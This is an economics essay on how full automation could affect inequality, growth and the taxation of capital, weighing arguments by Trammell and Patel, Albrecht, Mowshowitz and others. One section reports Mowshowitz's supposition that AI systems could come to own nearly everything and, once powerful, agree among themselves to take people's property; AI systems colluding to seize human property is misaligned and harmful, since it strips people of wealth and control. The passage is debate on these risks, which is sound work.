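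Poor countries lose an advantage for a similar reason. A poor country might have the same technology as a rich one but a tenth as much capital per worker. In the Cobb-Douglas formula with a capital share of one third, its income per person would be 46 per cent of the rich country's, and its capital would earn 4.6 times as much. This higher return attracts investment, which helps the poor country catch up. Under full automation, capital earns the same everywhere, so the poor country has only a tenth of the rich country's income per person, and investors have no particular reason to go there. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz made this argument in 2021.

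Countries with valuable natural resources might still catch up. The Gulf states have few skilled workers, but their oil has attracted American data centres. But even if the poorest countries owned all of the world's natural resources, they would earn only about 5 per cent of world income from them at today's share. Foreigners also own many of these resources, and Piketty puts foreign ownership at about half in South Africa.

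### How much inequality requires full automation?

Albrecht objects to Trammell and Patel's inference that labour's share will fall to zero if machines can easily replace workers. Capital's share could instead settle at 60 or 70 per cent if the return on capital fell to what savers require. He thinks obsolescence makes this more likely, because the fast progress that lets machines replace workers also raises what each machine must earn in a year.

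This overstates the obstacle. If chips lose 30 per cent of their value because next year's chips do the same work for 30 per cent less, the same savings will buy 43 per cent more computing power next year. Losses from physical wear have no such offset. In Hanson's model, the number of machine workers grows by 80 per cent a year even though computer prices keep halving.

Inequality could be very high even if the labour share did not fall to zero, which Albrecht rightly calls an extreme case. If the Gini coefficient is 0.4 for wages and 0.9 for capital income, a capital share of 70 per cent gives a coefficient of 0.75 for total income. Ownership could also become more concentrated even if capital stopped accumulating, because the return would settle at the level that the most patient families require, and less patient families would gradually spend their savings.

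### Would human property survive?

Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, finds it odd that AI could become so capable while people still controlled it and today's property laws still applied. He considers it more realistic that people would lose control. If people kept control, he would expect such abundance to change how they think about property. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Dos Capital* and develops the objection.

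Mowshowitz accepts that inequality would grow without limit if all of Trammell and Patel's assumptions held, but thinks several of them would fail. If AI systems could own property, those that sought the highest returns would eventually own nearly everything, even if everyone respected human property. If AI systems couldn't own property, an economy in which they did all the work would be hard to run. And if they gained most of the power, they could agree to respect each other's property and take people's, as powerful groups have done to weaker ones in the past.

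The AI researcher Jan Kulveit also expects people's share of capital to fall towards zero, because rapid change creates new kinds of capital and AI systems would be better than people at choosing which to buy.

Trammell and Patel focus on whether voters could keep control of the state. One theory holds that democracy spread because industry depended on workers, who could organise. If so, workers who lose their economic importance also lose their political power. Trammell and Patel reply that people can also get power from the ability to destroy things, which AI may spread widely. They think that, with some imagination, a society could share power widely enough to give everyone a say in its laws.

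Their reply is weak. As Kulveit points out, biological weapons threaten people much more than they threaten a state that runs on machines, and a state afraid of its citizens would have a reason to control them more tightly. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that a robot army would make revolutions easier to suppress.

Thompson and Mowshowitz may well be right that today's shareholders cannot count on owning the wealth of the distant future. This weakens the forecast that their heirs will own nearly everything, but it gives no reason to expect equality. If property no longer determined who got what, whoever held power would decide, and the result could be even less equal. One of Mowshowitz's readers adds that extreme inequality could undermine property rights, because people without a stake in the existing order have little reason to defend it.

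### Absolute and relative living standards

Mowshowitz also doubts that inequality would matter much if everyone were rich. He would happily accept a thousand times what he has now, and an end to ageing, in a world where other people owned galaxies. He cites a recent analysis in *Nature* that concluded that economic inequality is not associated with worse well-being or mental health. But Patel finds such inequality hard to justify even if everyone else has $10 million a year.

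If output grew enough, preventing poverty would take only a small share of it. If output per person rose a hundredfold, one per cent of that would equal today's average income. Mowshowitz accepts that someone must make the transfer, because people with neither valuable labour nor capital would otherwise die. He would call it charity, since the recipients would by then have no way to insist on it.

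The stronger reason to care about relative wealth is that the rich can use their wealth to gain political power, a danger Mowshowitz takes seriously. The research on well-being does not address this danger, and the inequality in those studies is far below a Gini coefficient of 0.95. If people without capital live on transfers, their absolute living standard depends on political decisions that the owners of capital may control.

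### Taxing capital

Trammell and Patel recommend a global tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes. They argue that redistribution should become easier in one respect, because governments would no longer have to let people keep most of their income to encourage hard work. Mowshowitz replies that taxes would still affect what owners tell their robots to do.

When growth comes from accumulating capital, a tax on its return lowers the growth rate:

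growth = [(1 − tax rate) × return − ρ] / θ

Suppose the return is 15 per cent, ρ is 1 per cent and θ is 1. Without a tax, the economy grows by 14 per cent a year. A 20 per cent tax on the return cuts growth to 11 per cent, and after 50 years the economy is about a quarter of the size it would have been without the tax. In Solow's model, by contrast, lower saving reduces the level of output but not its long-run growth.

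A higher tax slows growth, which also hurts the people who live on the proceeds. Under a 10 per cent tax they would at first receive half as much as under a 20 per cent tax, but growth would be faster, at 12.5 per cent, and after about half a century they would receive more. How much to tax therefore depends on how the government weighs people alive now against those who come later.

Albrecht raises a different problem, that taxing capital can lower wages while production still needs workers. If savers insist on the same return after tax, they save less until capital is scarce enough to earn that return, and wages fall. In the Cobb-Douglas formula with a capital share of one third, a 20 per cent tax on capital income eventually lowers the capital stock by 28 per cent and the wage by 11 per cent. The tax raises 6 per cent of the original output, but workers lose wages equal to 7 per cent of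 it, so they are worse off even if the government gives them all the revenue.

Explosive accumulation and a capital tax that helps workers are both possible at different times, though Albrecht concludes that Trammell and Patel cannot claim both. If machines are perfect substitutes for workers and nothing else is scarce, the wage does not depend on the amount of capital. A capital tax then slows growth without lowering wages, and people who own no capital benefit from the transfer it funds. Any loss to workers from the tax also depends on savers accepting nothing less than a fixed return. In the model of Moll and colleagues, savers accept a somewhat lower return, so owners bear part of the tax.

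### Capital flight

Owners can also avoid a tax by investing elsewhere, and Trammell and Patel point out that they can do this without moving any existing machines. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. If the investor reinvests all returns in the other country, that country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after about eight years at a return of 5 per cent, or about a year and a half at 30 per cent. The shift is faster still if equipment wears out or becomes obsolete quickly.

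Today, a shortage of skilled workers limits where investors can put a factory. Robot factories could go almost anywhere, perhaps even in international waters or outer space. Tax havens could become much more powerful. Large countries can now threaten havens with sanctions because havens have small economies, but a country that attracted most of the world's new capital might soon outgrow all the others. These changes would make a worldwide agreement more valuable but harder to keep.

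Mowshowitz is less worried about capital flight on a planetary scale, because powerful governments can restrict capital movements and force weaker governments to cooperate. But he doubts they would want to once voters no longer mattered economically or militarily. Even a perfect agreement between governments would not solve Albrecht's problem, because people everywhere could still respond to the tax by saving less.

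### Consumption, land and inheritance

A flat tax on consumption avoids the harm to saving. It takes the same fraction of what people spend now and what they spend later, so nobody gains by spending sooner. The government could give everyone an equal share of the revenue.

The drawback of taxing spending is that a fast-growing economy consumes little. In the example with 14 per cent growth and no tax on capital, owners consume only a fifteenth of their income and reinvest the rest. To raise 5 per cent of output, the tax would have to take three quarters of what they spent. A flat tax also does not stop ownership from becoming more concentrated. A tax rate that rises with spending affects the rich more, but they may wait to spend until a future government lowers it.

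A tax on land and other natural resources has neither of the capital tax's costs, because owners cannot move land abroad or produce less of it. But the government can't collect more than the land earns, or nobody would want to own it. Trammell and Patel think this limits the revenue to about 5 per cent of income. (Assessors also struggle to separate the value of a field from that of its irrigation system.)

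If a land tax raised 5 per cent of total income and the government shared it equally, each person would receive a twentieth of the average income. In an economy that had grown a hundredfold, this would be five times today's average income. The tax could therefore end absolute poverty, but it would hardly change relative incomes. If land ownership is as unequal as other ownership, the Gini coefficient would fall only from 0.95 to 0.90. A flat tax on all income, with the revenue shared equally, would need a rate of 56 per cent to bring the coefficient down to its present 0.42. If land and energy later became the main limits on growth, their share of income would rise and the land tax could raise much more.

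Taxing inheritances probably reduces saving by less than taxing living owners does. People tend to care less about what their heirs will have than about their own future spending, and roughly half of what they leave is money they had kept in case they lived longer. Trammell and Patel propose taxing large inheritances and adding to small ones, perhaps with a grant to every newborn. Such grants would gradually shift wealth towards families with many children. Mowshowitz objects that if AI cures ageing, the richest people may never leave an inheritance to tax.

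Governments could also limit saving directly by requiring rich people to spend a minimum fraction of their wealth each year, as foundations must. Trammell and Patel describe this as a clumsy 100 per cent tax on saving above a limit. Mowshowitz expects it to cause enormous waste. "Spending" would also be hard to define, since a rich person could claim that funding research is consumption.

### Public and employee ownership

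A government could buy capital instead of taxing its owners. Suppose a public fund buys a tenth of all capital in the untaxed economy of the example. The fund earns 15 per cent a year, but it must grow by 14 per cent a year, as other capital does, to keep its share. It can therefore pay out only 1 per cent of its value each year. These payments would be less than 1 per cent of output, but they would grow by 14 per cent a year and be about a hundred times as large after 35 years. If the fund paid out all its earnings, people would receive 15 times as much at first, but after 35 years its share of all capital would have fallen from 10 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

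The government also has to acquire its stake, by taxing, borrowing or taking shares from their owners. Trammell and Patel consider the extreme case in which the state owns all capital and shares the income equally. They note that such an economy would not need central planning, because AI managers could still compete. But the government would hold all economic power, and avoiding that is probably the main reason to keep private ownership in an automated economy.

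Governments could also help small savers earn what large investors earn, by letting banks invest deposits more freely or by making it easier for fast-growing firms to sell shares to the public. The first change would leave taxpayers covering larger losses when investments failed, and neither would help people who have nothing to invest.

Employee ownership gives capital to the people who work with it, so few people benefit when capital needs few workers. If the 50 to 150 employees of Krugman's $8.2 billion data centre owned it, each would have a stake worth between $55 million and $164 million, while a nurse or a shop assistant would own very little. Firms without employees would have nobody to give shares to. Employee ownership could therefore spread wealth during a transition only if workers received shares in many firms before losing their jobs.

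Governments could also treat compute as a public resource, as some countries treat oil, and give everyone an equal amount to use or rent out. If people could not sell their entitlement, nobody could lose it through one bad decision. But unlike oil, compute exists only because somebody keeps investing in it. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that the processors used for AI lose 30 per cent of their value a year, so a single grant of compute would keep only about 3 per cent of its value after ten years. To last, the entitlement would have to include a share of all new compute, which would in effect tax investors for building it. Charging for scarce sites and power connections would do less harm, as with a land tax, but would raise money only while those remained scarce.
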